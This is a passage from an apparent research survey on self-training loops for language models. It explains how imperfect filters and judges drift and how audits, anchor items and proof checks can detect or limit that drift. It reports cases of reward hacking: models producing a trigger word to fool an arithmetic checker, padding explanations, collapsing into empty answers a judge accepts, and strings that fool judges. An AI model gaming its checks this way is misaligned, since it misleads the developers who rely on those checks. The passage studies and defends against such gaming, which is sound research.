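initial error rate × initial share of errors accepted.

In the simulation, the student began with an error rate of 43.8%, and the checker accepted 76.4% of the errors. Even if training removed every error the checker could catch, about 33% of all answers (43.8% × 76.4%) would still be wrong.

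The simulated loops did somewhat better than this. The error rate ended at 24.9% when the student trained only on corrections and at 29.6% when it also trained on its own accepted answers. Learning from caught errors also fixed some of the uncaught ones, so the product is closer to a rough ceiling on the remaining error than a floor. With a perfect checker, no errors reached the user. The error rate measured with the imperfect checker ended at about 4.6% in both training setups.

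The simulation's design nearly guarantees a floor, because its artificial classification task had a fixed region where the checker accepted anything. The more informative result is that training on accepted answers left more errors. The error rate still fell in both loops, so this is a leak rather than drift. No experiment with real language models has tested the prediction, because that would require a loop that improves the student.

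### Auditing a random sample of accepted attempts

The most direct way to look for falling precision is to apply a reference check to a random sample of accepted attempts in every round. The share that passes estimates the filter's precision. Rounds are comparable only if they use the same tasks or tasks of equal difficulty. The exploitation rate used with the rubric judges is a similar measure, but it covers only newly earned credit.

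The sample can be fairly small. Suppose precision starts at 95%, and a developer wants an 80% chance of noticing if it falls to 90%, with at most a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed. NIST's *Sample sizes required*, a page in the US standards agency's statistics handbook, derives a formula for such problems by approximating the count of errors with a normal curve. For a one-sided test, which looks only for a fall, the sample size is

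n = [(1.645 × √(0.95 × 0.05) + 0.84 × √(0.90 × 0.10)) / 0.05]² ≈ 150.

In the formula, 1.645 sets the false-alarm rate, 0.84 sets the chance of detecting a fall in precision, and the 0.05 in the denominator is the size of that fall. On average, 150 accepted attempts contain 7.5 errors at 95% precision and 15 at 90%. The approximation is slightly optimistic. By exact calculation, an alarm at 13 or more errors would go off about 4% of the time when precision is still 95%, and about 75% of the time when it has fallen to 90%. NIST advises using the approximation only when the sample should contain at least five errors, which at 95% precision means at least 100 attempts.

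The required number depends on what the developer knows and wants to detect. It barely changes whether the filter accepted two thousand attempts or two million. The same formula, adapted for the second row, gives these figures.

| Situation | Accepted attempts to check per round |
|---|---|
| Fall from 95% to 90%, starting precision known exactly | 150 |
| Same fall, starting precision estimated from a sample of the same size | 340 |
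| Same fall, reference check misses half the false positives | 310 |
| Fall from 95% to 93%, starting precision known exactly | 820 |

The third row is realistic. When Rao and colleagues had mathematics PhDs and language models grade accepted solutions, the PhDs found false positives at more than twice the rate the models did. If a reference check misses half the errors, a fall from 95% to 90% looks like one from 97.5% to 95%.

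The developer should compare each round's figure with the figure from round one, because a loop that lost one point per round would look steady if only neighboring rounds were compared. Repeated testing also makes a false alarm more likely. If a test has a 5% false-alarm rate and is run independently in each of ten rounds, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 40%.

An audit of accepted attempts doesn't measure how much correct work the filter rejects. In the three-filter example, the lopsided filter drifted because it rejected a fifth of correct attempts. A sample of accepted attempts would show the falling precision but not its cause, so it helps to check some rejected attempts too. The audit also can't distinguish a loosened rule from model mistakes that have become more convincing.

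Finding a problem through random audits takes much less work than fixing it. Rajput and colleagues simulated auditing a random 40% of items and training on the errors found. This lowered the final error rate only from 25% to 22%, because most of the audited items were ones the checker already handled well.

### When a better model makes a good filter look worse

Some audits of fresh outputs give false alarms for a different reason. Success often has several parts, and a filter may check only one of them. In the game-writing loop, the filter checked that a game launched but not that it followed the brief. Suppose a developer measures such a filter by its AUC, the chance that it scores a random success above a random failure, counting ties as half. If the launch check never makes a mistake, then

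AUC = 1 − (share of failures that launch) / 2.

Before self-training, about 4% of the failed games launched, so a perfect launch check would have had an AUC of 0.98. After three rounds, about 32% of the failures launched but ignored the brief, so the same check would have had an AUC of 0.84. The check would seem to have become less accurate only because the model had learned to write games that launch.

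In *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits*, Cieślak and Łubiński (2026) derived this formula and found the effect in several settings. On school mathematics, the AUC of an exact check of answer format fell from 0.92 to 0.52, barely better than guessing, while the model's true success rate rose from 30% to 65%.

Retraining a good filter in response to such an alarm can damage it. In another test, models designed programs for processing heart signals, and the filter checked whether each design fit the device's time and memory limits. Cieślak and Łubiński retrained the filter on fresh designs from an improved model, using overall success as the label. On the original model's designs, the AUC for detecting violations of those limits fell from 1.00 to about 0.9 for one kind of filter and below 0.6 for another. When they retrained with labels for the limits and mixed in designs from the original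 model, the AUC stayed at 1.00. These filters were small classifiers, and nobody has repeated the test with a language-model judge.

The remedy is to measure a filter on the kind of failure it exists to catch. This takes more labeling as the model improves, because those failures become rarer. If only 5% of the remaining failures are of that kind, finding 100 of them means labeling about 2,000 failures. Saving them in early rounds, when they are common, takes less work.

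### Re-scoring the same items with each new judge

Saved items can also show whether a judge's rule has changed. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) developed this method for companies that use a judge model to score a live product. The judge runs on a provider's servers and may change without notice. If scores fall, the company can't tell whether the product got worse or the judge got stricter. A judge that becomes more lenient is even harder to notice, because scores rise and a monitor that checks only for falling scores won't flag the change.

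Li's solution is to have the current judge re-score, at regular intervals, a set of anchor items that people have scored in advance. Since the items and the human scores never change, the average gap between the judge's scores and the human scores can change only if the judge changes.

Deciding when the gap has really moved takes some care. Li's sequential test works like a series of bets, starting with a stake of 1. For each re-scored anchor, let g be the judge's score minus the human score, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and let g₀ be its average at the start. A bet that the judge has become more lenient multiplies the stake by

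1 + λ(g − g₀),

where λ is the size of the bet, chosen using only earlier anchors. Another stake bets that the judge has become harsher. If the judge hasn't changed, the factor averages exactly 1, so the stake has no tendency to grow. By a theorem called Ville's inequality, the chance that such a stake ever reaches 100 is then at most 1 in 100, however often anyone looks. Li ran ten stakes at once, for two directions on each of five qualities, and raised an alarm when any of them reached 100. The chance of ever raising a false alarm was therefore at most 10%.

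Suppose that, on a scale from 0 to 1, a judge scored answers 0.05 above the human scores at first and 0.12 above them after an update. Then g₀ is 0.525 and g averages 0.56. With a λ of 1.5, each anchor multiplies the stake by about 1.05, and the stake passes 100 after about 90 anchors. Variation between items would slow the stake's growth.

Li tested the method on a real version change from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash, which raised average scores by up to 0.07. With 200 anchors and one re-scoring for every five product responses, the method detected the change in all 60 runs, with a median delay of about 500 responses, or 100 re-scorings. With 50 anchors and one re-scoring for every twenty responses, it detected the change in only 4 runs. On a second dataset of short Reddit post summaries, the first setup detected the change in 50 of 60 runs.

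Li describes repeating an ordinary significance test after every new observation as the usual industry practice. This method was far less reliable, raising a false alarm on 75% of streams in which nothing had changed.

In a self-training loop, the developer usually knows when the judge changes, so re-scoring the whole anchor set after each round is simpler. The sequential test is still useful for limiting false alarms over many rounds. The anchors should include plenty of near-misses, because a slightly looser rule may not change any verdict on excellent or hopeless attempts. They must also stay out of training, or a model that judges its own work could learn the right scores for only those items.

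Li also notes that the human scores can go out of date if people's standards change, and that averaging over all the anchors dilutes the difference if the judge has changed on only one topic.

### What a fixed set of items misses

Anchors cannot reveal a new kind of error that passes an unchanged rule, because the only mistakes in an anchor set are those that somebody had seen or imagined when choosing it. In the programming example at the start, the three unit tests would keep giving each saved program the same verdict it got before, so the anchors would show no change while precision fell from 50% to 43% to 36%. Mahmoud and colleagues' weak rubric judge also never changed, so anchors would have shown no change while a growing share of the credit it gave was wrong.

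A developer can learn more by testing the filter on both saved and fresh attempts. The developer keeps a copy of the original filter, then runs it and the current version on failed attempts at the same tasks from an early and a late round. The table below uses invented figures to show the share of failures each version accepts.

| | Filter from round 1 | Filter from round 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Failures from round 1 | 20% | 35% |
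| Failures from round 5 | 40% | 60% |

A developer who measured each filter only on its own round's failures would see the acceptance rate rise from 20% to 60% and not know why. In the top row, the new filter accepts more of the same failures, so the rule has loosened. The first column shows that the model's failures have also become harder for the old filter to catch. If the filter were a fixed test suite, the two columns would be identical.

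Developers can also plant faults and look for weaknesses before training begins. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) did this on a task where a model explains why an access-control program allowed or blocked an action. The explanation cites features of the request, such as the user's role, and an exact program can work out which features mattered. The researchers wrote explanations of known quality, including some padded with irrelevant features, and measured how often several flawed checkers preferred the worse of two. One checker, which tested only whether the cited features were enough to settle the decision, preferred the worse explanation 21% of the time because its rule did not penalize padding.

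Training a 4-billion-parameter model against this checker produced the padding the researchers had predicted. In one late example, the model cited eight features where three mattered. The checker's score reached 0.940 while the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Training with the exact program raised the true score to 0.871.

The direction of the harm was the same in all ten repeat runs, clearly in seven, but the advance measurements did not explain the variation in its size. The rate of wrong preferences alone also did not predict the outcome, because checkers with random noise could have similar rates, yet the noise only diluted what the model learned. It also mattered whether a checker scored explanations too high or too low on average. Zhang's audit of test suites before training has a similar purpose, but it uses the model's own programs, so it doesn't depend on someone thinking of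 the right fault.

### A signal from the model's own probabilities

Where a reference check is too expensive to run often, Mahmoud and colleagues propose a measure that needs no second judge, the self-internalization gap. It compares how a model writes when it can see the rubric with how it writes when it can't. At each checkpoint, the model writes ten responses to each of 300 prompts with the rubric in its instructions. The researchers then calculate how probable the same model finds each response with and without the rubric:

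gap = average log-probability per token without the rubric − average log-probability per token with it.

The gap is normally negative because the responses were written with the rubric in view. If the average log-probability per token (a word or part of a word) is −0.75 without the rubric and −0.60 with it, the gap is −0.15, so hiding the rubric makes each token about 14% less probable on average. A gap closer to zero suggests that the model has learned to do what the rubric requires without seeing it.

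Over each of the four main runs, the gap closely followed the score from the panel of three stronger models, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97. It peaked within 100 training steps of the panel score. With the weak judge, both peaked in the middle of training, while the training reward kept rising until the end or close to it. A developer could therefore have used the gap to decide when to stop. Mahmoud and colleagues found the same pattern with larger models, and longer responses did not explain it.

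Any two measures that rise early and then level off will correlate strongly, so the high correlations are limited evidence. The agreement between the peaks is better evidence, but each condition had only one training run. The gap also measures the model, not the filter, so a reversal doesn't show which criteria the judge is getting wrong or whether its rule has changed.

The method also cannot reveal a flaw in the rubric. With the strong judge, the gap kept closing until the end of training, but judges who did not see the rubric rated the final medical model well below the untrained one. The method requires access to the model's probabilities and a written standard to show the model. Nobody has tested it on loops filtered by unit tests or majority votes.

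### What to report

Few published experiments include enough of these measurements to show whether a standard drifted. Gupta and Joshi recommend a reporting protocol to make results comparable. The protocol items below are the most relevant to drift.

| What to report | What it helps to detect |
|---|---|
| The filter's exact version and settings | A change in the rule between rounds or studies |
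| False-positive and false-negative rates on the model's own outputs, at the start and end of training | Growing leniency toward the model's current mistakes |
| A reference score beside the training reward | A reward that rises without real improvement |
| Results from the best and the final checkpoint | A decline late in training |
| Several training seeds, or a measure of variation | Differences due to chance |
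| For self-labeled loops, the accuracy of rewards as well as labels | Wrong rewards that label accuracy alone would hide |

They also recommend testing model judges with responses designed to fool them, and reporting results problem by problem, since an average can hide losses.

The error rates on the model's own outputs are the most important addition, because a test on a fixed set can't measure how the filter handles mistakes the model has only recently begun to make. Precision should be reported with them, because the false-positive rate can rise even when the loop is improving. With the selective filter in the three-filter example, the false-positive rate rises from 14% to 50% after one round, while precision rises from 75% to 86%.

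Measuring only at the start and end can also miss a temporary dip, like the one Qwen had when the arithmetic checker rewarded the word "python" 80% of the time. Measuring at regular checkpoints would show such a dip, and a developer could use those measurements to see which earlier version of the model to go back to.

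## Ways to tie the filter to a fixed outside standard

A developer who finds that a filter's precision is falling can mix human-written or otherwise trusted examples into every round's training data, or train each new model from the original model instead of the latest one. Both precautions are easy and limit how much error a new model inherits, but the filter still accepts the same mistakes.

In round one, 55% of what the lopsided filter from the three-filter example accepts is correct. Suppose each new model starts from the original and training moves it halfway toward the accepted mix. Precision then falls to 51% in the next round and eventually settles at 43%, instead of falling toward zero. Precision also settles, at 44%, if 10% known correct work is added to every batch, as in the earlier calculation. In both cases, the filter ends up accepting more wrong work than correct work.

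Zhou and colleagues took both precautions in their game-writing loop, but the share of launched games that followed the brief still fell. Harder briefs may explain part of the drop. Neither precaution could have made the launch check reject a game that ignored its brief. Rejecting such games requires outside information about which attempts the filter misjudges.

### A trusted check every few steps

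Egashira and colleagues tried the simplest way of supplying a fixed outside standard, which was to replace their flawed arithmetic checkers with the exact one on a fixed fraction of training steps. Where a flawed checker had caused a plateau, using the exact checker on one step in ten was mostly enough to turn the plateau into a delay. Where a flawed checker had caused a collapse, one step in ten only slowed the collapse slightly, and preventing the collapse required the exact checker on every second step.

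The difference probably comes from the flawed steps between the exact ones. The model learns nothing from flawed steps on a plateau, so it keeps what it learns from the exact steps. During a collapse, the flawed steps do damage that the exact steps have to reverse.

In most cases, the models learned to do correct arithmetic but kept producing the trigger alongside it, so the flawed checker's false-positive rate still rose to 1. A developer who then stopped the exact checks would have a filter that accepts everything the model writes.

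Nobody has run the same experiment with rejection sampling, but the copying calculation suggests that the right interval between trusted checks depends on how fast errors gain on correct work. Under the lopsided filter, near-misses gain 25% per round. A trusted check that accepts all correct work and removes 80% of near-misses would keep them from gaining over time if it replaced the filter every eighth round. A trick that always passes gains 67% per round on honest attempts that are right 60% of the time, so the same check would have to replace the filter every third round.

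### Asking for a proof of the majority answer

Loops that learn from majority votes can apply outside evidence to selected labels instead of selected steps. Gupta and Joshi conclude from three experiments, which use that evidence in different ways, that a little outside checking recovers most of the loss.

In *JURY-RL*, Chen, Fu and colleagues (2026) choose an answer by vote and require a proof before rewarding it. The model attempts each problem eight times. Software translates the problem and the most common answer into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof, and then searches for a proof. If it finds one, the attempts with that answer earn the reward.

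When no proof turns up, it is hard to decide what to reward, because the majority answer may be wrong or the search may have failed. If no attempt is rewarded, the model learns nothing. The researchers' rule slightly penalizes the majority answer and rewards the other answers according to how common each is among the non-majority attempts. Suppose five attempts answer 10, two answer 12 and one answers 7, and no proof of 10 is found. The attempts answering 12 then each get a GRPO weight of about +1.2, the one answering 7 gets −2.3, and the five answering 10 get almost zero.

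The researchers trained three models on 7,500 problems from MATH. The table gives average percentage scores on nine benchmarks in mathematics, programming and general skills.

| Reward | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer key | 35.56 | 31.53 | 43.90 |
| Majority vote, no proof | 32.64 | 30.92 | 41.42 |
| Proof, otherwise their own rule | 35.40 | 31.85 | 43.90 |
| Proof, otherwise nothing | 33.48 | 30.63 | 43.23 |
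| Proof, otherwise the majority answer | 28.26 | 30.55 | 34.16 |

With Chen and colleagues' own rule, the proof check matched the answer key on all three models. The rule in the last row rewards the majority answer whether or not a proof exists, exactly as plain voting does. Chen and colleagues attribute its low scores to rewarding a majority that failed verification, but plain voting rewards those majorities too. The two identical rules ended 4.4 and 7.3 points apart on the Qwen models, so the gap must come from chance, such as when each run collapsed, or from some other difference between the runs. Gaps of a point or two elsewhere in the table are therefore weak evidence, including the advantage of their own rule over giving no reward.

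A run with Qwen2.5-7B gives more useful evidence about drift. Over 400 steps, the share of majority answers with a proof rose from 53% to 71%, and the share that were correct rose from 51% to 68%. Precision stayed near 85%, so wrong answers made up a roughly constant 15% of those that passed the filter.

The check also misses correct answers that lost the vote, which happened on 5% to 9% of problems. Trying to prove the two or three most popular answers did not visibly improve results, because on roughly four fifths of the problems where the majority was wrong, none of the eight attempts was right.

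### Choosing which labels to buy

Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, assume that a developer can afford true answers to 20% of the problems and ask which ones to buy. They measure the value of a label by how much it would change the training update:

gap = length of (GRPO weights under the true answer − GRPO weights under the majority answer).

In the example with votes split five, two and one, suppose the correct answer is 12, which got two votes. The majority label gives each 10 a weight of +0.77 and everything else −1.29, while the true answer gives each 12 a weight of +1.73 and everything else −0.58. The vector of differences between the two sets of eight weights has a length of 5.3. If none of the eight attempts were correct, the true answer would give every attempt a weight of zero, and the length would be only 2.8. A true label is therefore most useful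 when the model sometimes finds the right answer but a wrong answer gets more votes.

Nobody can calculate this gap before buying the label, so the researchers' method, CARE, estimates it. Two small classifiers, trained on the labels bought so far, use the split of the votes, the length of the answers and the model's internal activity. CARE accepts the votes that look most reliable, buys labels for the most valuable of the remaining problems and drops the rest. The table shows average scores on six sets of math problems.

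| Labels | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority votes only | 23.18 | 32.03 | 36.52 |
| 20% true, chosen at random, others by vote | 22.86 | 32.15 | 35.46 |
| 20% true, largest actual gap, others by vote | 22.76 | 34.95 | 39.51 |
| CARE | 25.67 | 37.07 | 43.59 |
| All true | 26.69 | 41.14 | 44.59 |

Adding true labels for a random fifth of the problems did not help when the other problems kept their voted labels. When Wang and colleagues trained only on the fifth with true labels, random selection did better. The true labels were useful, but wrong votes on the other problems had canceled their benefit. CARE gains from discarding doubtful votes as well as from choosing which problems get true labels. That also explains how it can beat selection by the actual gap, which kept every remaining vote.

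In a separate test, the researchers used the answer key to remove wrong votes, and training stayed stable. Without that correction, the votes became steadily less accurate before the model's performance collapsed. An outside standard can thus protect a self-training loop even if it is used only to remove bad labels.

### A noisy check as extra votes

In *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Liao, Röhrich and colleagues (2026) used a much less reliable check. A small language model rewrote each solution as a short Python program. If the program's output matched the solution's answer, the solution got extra votes, and five votes instead of one worked best. The model trained on the test problems without seeing their answers.

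The precision of this check was only 25% to 39%, depending on the model that wrote the solutions, largely because few solutions were correct. For the model with 25% precision, the published accuracy and recall imply that about 13% of solutions were correct. The check passed 52% of those and about 24% of the wrong ones. Its J index is therefore about 0.28, so a pass is weak evidence that a solution is correct.

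Weighted voting beat plain voting in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark. The largest relative gain was on AIME contest problems, where one model rose from 15.8% to 20.8%. Many of the other gains were smaller than the variation between repeated evaluations, but gains in all 15 combinations would be unlikely if the check had no effect.

The same check worked less well as a hard filter, where only passing solutions could vote. Suppose 30 of 64 solutions are correct but the rewriting fails on all of them, while three solutions with the same wrong answer pass. Under a hard filter, the wrong answer wins by three votes to none. If each passing solution instead gets five votes and each failing one gets one, the correct answer wins by 30 to 15. A check that often rejects correct work is therefore safer as one piece of evidence among several.

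A stronger outside tool, a logic solver, made a much larger difference on puzzles about characters who always lie or always tell the truth. The language model translated solutions into constraints for the solver. Accuracy was 52% before training, 49% after training on plain votes and 79% with the solver's help. By contrast, a small verifier with 0.5 billion parameters made the labels less stable than plain voting did.

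### Repairing the filter after it fails

Developers can also collect the failed attempts that a filter accepted and use them to correct the filter before the next round. Gupta and Joshi describe the closest test, in which a language-model judge gave yes-or-no verdicts. In five of ten runs on MATH, the trained model collapsed, mostly into empty answers that the judge accepted. The researchers searched for short strings that made the judge accept wrong answers, then trained it to reject answers containing them. The average number of false positives per run fell from 655 to 42. Across two datasets, the retrained judges prevented all eight of the collapses that false positives had caused.

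A fresh search then found new strings that fooled the repaired judges 9% to 31% of the time. This is unsurprising, because the repair taught the judge about particular strings, and the second search looked for ones it had missed. Training a model amounts to a slower search of the same kind. Repeated repairs might still be enough in practice if each one fixes the weaknesses that the current model can exploit. But the researchers made their repair between complete training runs, with a single pairing of model and judge, so we don't know how many rounds of repair a loop would need.

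Test suites are easier to repair, since you can check a new test against a known correct program before using it. In one audit in the survey, 62% of the repair tests written by language models were defective and rejected the reference solution. A suite repaired with such tests would admit fewer bugs but also reject good programs, which is how the lopsided filter causes drift. With better safeguards, an automated process repaired nine of eleven exploitable programming tasks for $3.60 in total. In another study, stricter graders for tool-using models cut exploits from 6.5% to 0.8% of cases without lowering the genuine success rate.

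Every repair deliberately changes the filter's rule, so the developer has to re-score saved attempts before comparing rounds and should include older failures in the repair data.

### Training a verifier on reference solutions

*Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (Wu and Raghunathan, 2026) uses reference solutions to make a verifier better at finding errors. A model that can't find the flaw in a plausible solution can often find it by comparing the solution with a correct one, and the method depends on this.

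They therefore run the same model with two prompts, one as teacher and one as student. The teacher's prompt includes the problem, an attempt and the reference solution, while the student's leaves out the reference solution. Training moves the student's verdicts and written criticism toward the teacher's, with an added reward for correct verdicts. The trained verifier then checks attempts at new problems that have no reference solution.

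They tested it in a loop where Qwen3-8B writes a solution, the verifier accepts or criticizes it, and the model revises it up to 20 times. No weights change during this loop, but it has a weakness like the one in self-training. With an untrained verifier, scores kept rising with each revision while accuracy stalled. When the trained and untrained verifiers accepted the same share of solutions, those the trained one accepted were three to five times as likely to be correct.

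On mathematics problems that the model had solved less than a fifth of the time, final accuracy was 27.4% with the trained verifier and 20.6% with an untrained one. On science questions that the model had never solved in preliminary attempts, accuracy was 21.0% and 2.1%, respectively. Training the verifier only to give correct verdicts helped much less with the mathematics problems, so comparing with a full solution seems to matter.

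Wu and Raghunathan then froze the verifier and trained the writing model inside the loop. The verifier supplied criticism, but an answer key decided the reward for the final revision, so bad criticism could waste an attempt but not earn a reward for a wrong answer. The model's first attempts, made without the verifier, also improved from 36.7% to 47.7% on the hard problems. The same amount of further ordinary training brought no gain. However, they ran only one round, and a verifier trained on one model's errors may need new examples once that model has changed.

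*DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes a system in which the standard has to cover more. The system writes mathematical proofs and checks them, alternating between training the verifier and using it to improve the writer. The verifier sometimes reports nonexistent faults in sound proofs. A further check, called meta-verification, looks for these false reports and greatly reduces them. This makes the criticism more useful and should keep the verifier from rejecting too much correct work.

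As the proofs get harder, the system uses more computation to check them and uses the results as new labels for the verifier, without human graders. According to Wu and Raghunathan, the meta-verifier was trained with human feedback, so people helped set the standard at the start. The later labels depend on the system's own checks. More computation can average out random mistakes, but it can't expose a mistake that the verifier and the meta-verifier share. The system's strong results in competition mathematics show that the approach works well in practice, but not whether its standard stayed fixed.

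Wu and Raghunathan tried a similar idea, using GPT-5.2 to grade the verifier's criticism, and it had little effect. Because GPT-5.2 was a substitute for the original meta-verifier, the result is only weak evidence about *DeepSeekMath-V2* itself.

### Letting one reward decide whether the others count

Developers often combine a trusted measure, such as a correct answer, with easier ones, such as a short answer. If the rewards simply add up, the model can earn half the total by giving a short wrong answer. Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, instead make one reward the anchor, so that the other counts only when an attempt has satisfied the anchor:

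reward = anchor × (1 + λ × other reward) / (1 + λ).

When λ is 1, a wrong answer gets 0 however short it is, a long correct answer gets 0.5, and a short correct answer gets 1. The table shows the results for Qwen3-4B on mathematics problems, where "short" meant under 200 tokens.

| Reward | Problems solved within four tries | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 63.4% | 310 |
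| Correctness and brevity added | 22.0% | 9 |
| Brevity counts only if correct | 58.1% | 175 |

Giving the easy reward a small weight is less reliable. In one set of runs with a smaller model, the second reward went to negative answers, which are rarely correct. Every weight from 0.1 to 0.5 eventually led to almost nothing but negative answers. This happens because GRPO standardizes rewards within each group, which removes the effect of the weight when no attempt is correct. If two attempts in such a group of eight get the easy reward, their advantage is +1.73 and the others' is −0.58, whether the easy reward is worth 0.5 or 0.01. With the anchor, all eight get zero reward and the model learns nothing from the group.

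The same rule could apply to partial credit, so that extra points for style or completeness count only after a response has met an essential requirement. But problems so hard that no attempt meets the requirement would then provide no training signal.

Li and colleagues also propose a way to choose the anchor when it isn't obvious. They train a separate copy of the model on each reward for 300 steps and pick the reward that changes the model's output least. They reason that easily exploited rewards change it a lot. This method picked correctness in every test. On the mathematics problems, the other rewards changed the output 2.8 to 23 times as much as correctness did.

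But the test could give the wrong result for a lenient filter. A filter that accepted everything would win the comparison, because it would give the model nothing to learn and so cause no shift. The researchers acknowledge that a small shift does not guarantee agreement with the true goal. If a developer already knows which measure is more trustworthy, that knowledge is a better guide than the test.

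### What an outside standard costs

A strict outside check leaves less to train on. In Chen and colleagues' run, 47% of the majority answers had no proof at the start. One proof attempt per answer confirmed only about 30% of the correct ones, while 16 attempts confirmed nearly 90%. Final accuracy was similar with 1 or 16 attempts, but their method still got some training signal from unproved problems, whereas plain rejection sampling would get none. Wang and colleagues got their best results with the 4-billion-parameter model by accepting the vote on 25% of problems, obtaining labels for 20%, and dropping more than half.

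The missing problems are unlikely to be a random selection. Suppose a check confirms 90% of correct answers to easy problems and 30% of correct answers to hard ones. If the model produced equal numbers of correct answers to each, hard problems would supply only a quarter of the correct answers accepted. Gureja and colleagues found that requiring programs to pass more tests caused this kind of loss of hard problems, which hurt the trained model. Sampling more attempts at hard problems would restore some of the balance. But as with rejection sampling, it would also let in more wrong answers unless the check rarely accepts them.

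Checking methods vary widely in how much training time or labeled data they require. Gupta and Joshi report that a small verifier, consulted only when a rule-based checker rejected an answer, added 6% to the time per training step and raised scores by 2.6 to 2.8 points. A different combination of rules and a model verifier added 26% to training time and raised scores by 2.3 points. In Wang and colleagues' work, a 20% labeling budget on a dataset of about 17,000 problems requires about 3,500 true answers per pass. Their smallest model needed a 40% budget to match training on all the labels.

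Checking can also save tokens by making fewer attempts necessary. Liao and colleagues' tool check used 61% more tokens than plain voting when both used 64 attempts per problem. But 16 checked attempts produced a better model than 64 unchecked ones (20.0% against 15.8% on AIME) and used 60% fewer tokens. Where votes are often wrong, a developer with a fixed number of tokens may do better to use them on gathering evidence about each attempt than on generating more attempts.

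### When the outside standard is incomplete

A filter tied to an outside standard takes on that standard's gaps. With Lean, this can happen even when the check itself makes no mistakes. Suppose a problem asks for the positive number whose square is 9, and the translation into Lean leaves out the word "positive." Lean will then accept a proof that −3 is a solution. Chen and colleagues attribute most of their check's false positives to the steps before the proof, such as translation. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of five collections of formal problems that recorded 4,833 defects, including statements that were trivially true and others that nobody could prove.

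Answer keys have a different gap, because they don't test the reasoning. Graders working for Rao and colleagues found right answers with faulty reasoning, and a loop tied more firmly to a key would still accept such answers. A fixed standard can keep the rule from moving and still leave it wrong, as with the off-center filters in the regression model and the incomplete medical rubrics.

The experiments in this section could hardly have revealed such gaps, because most of them measured success with answer keys or test suites, the same kinds of standard they used as anchors. A result described as "as good as the answer key" is as good by the key's own measure. Finding what a standard leaves out requires a different kind of measure, such as having experts read a sample of accepted work without seeing the rubric or key.

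That measure has to stay out of training. Once a trusted check helps decide rewards, the model can learn to exploit the check's weaknesses too, and the developer needs another reference check. If the outside readers find a gap, the standard itself has to change.
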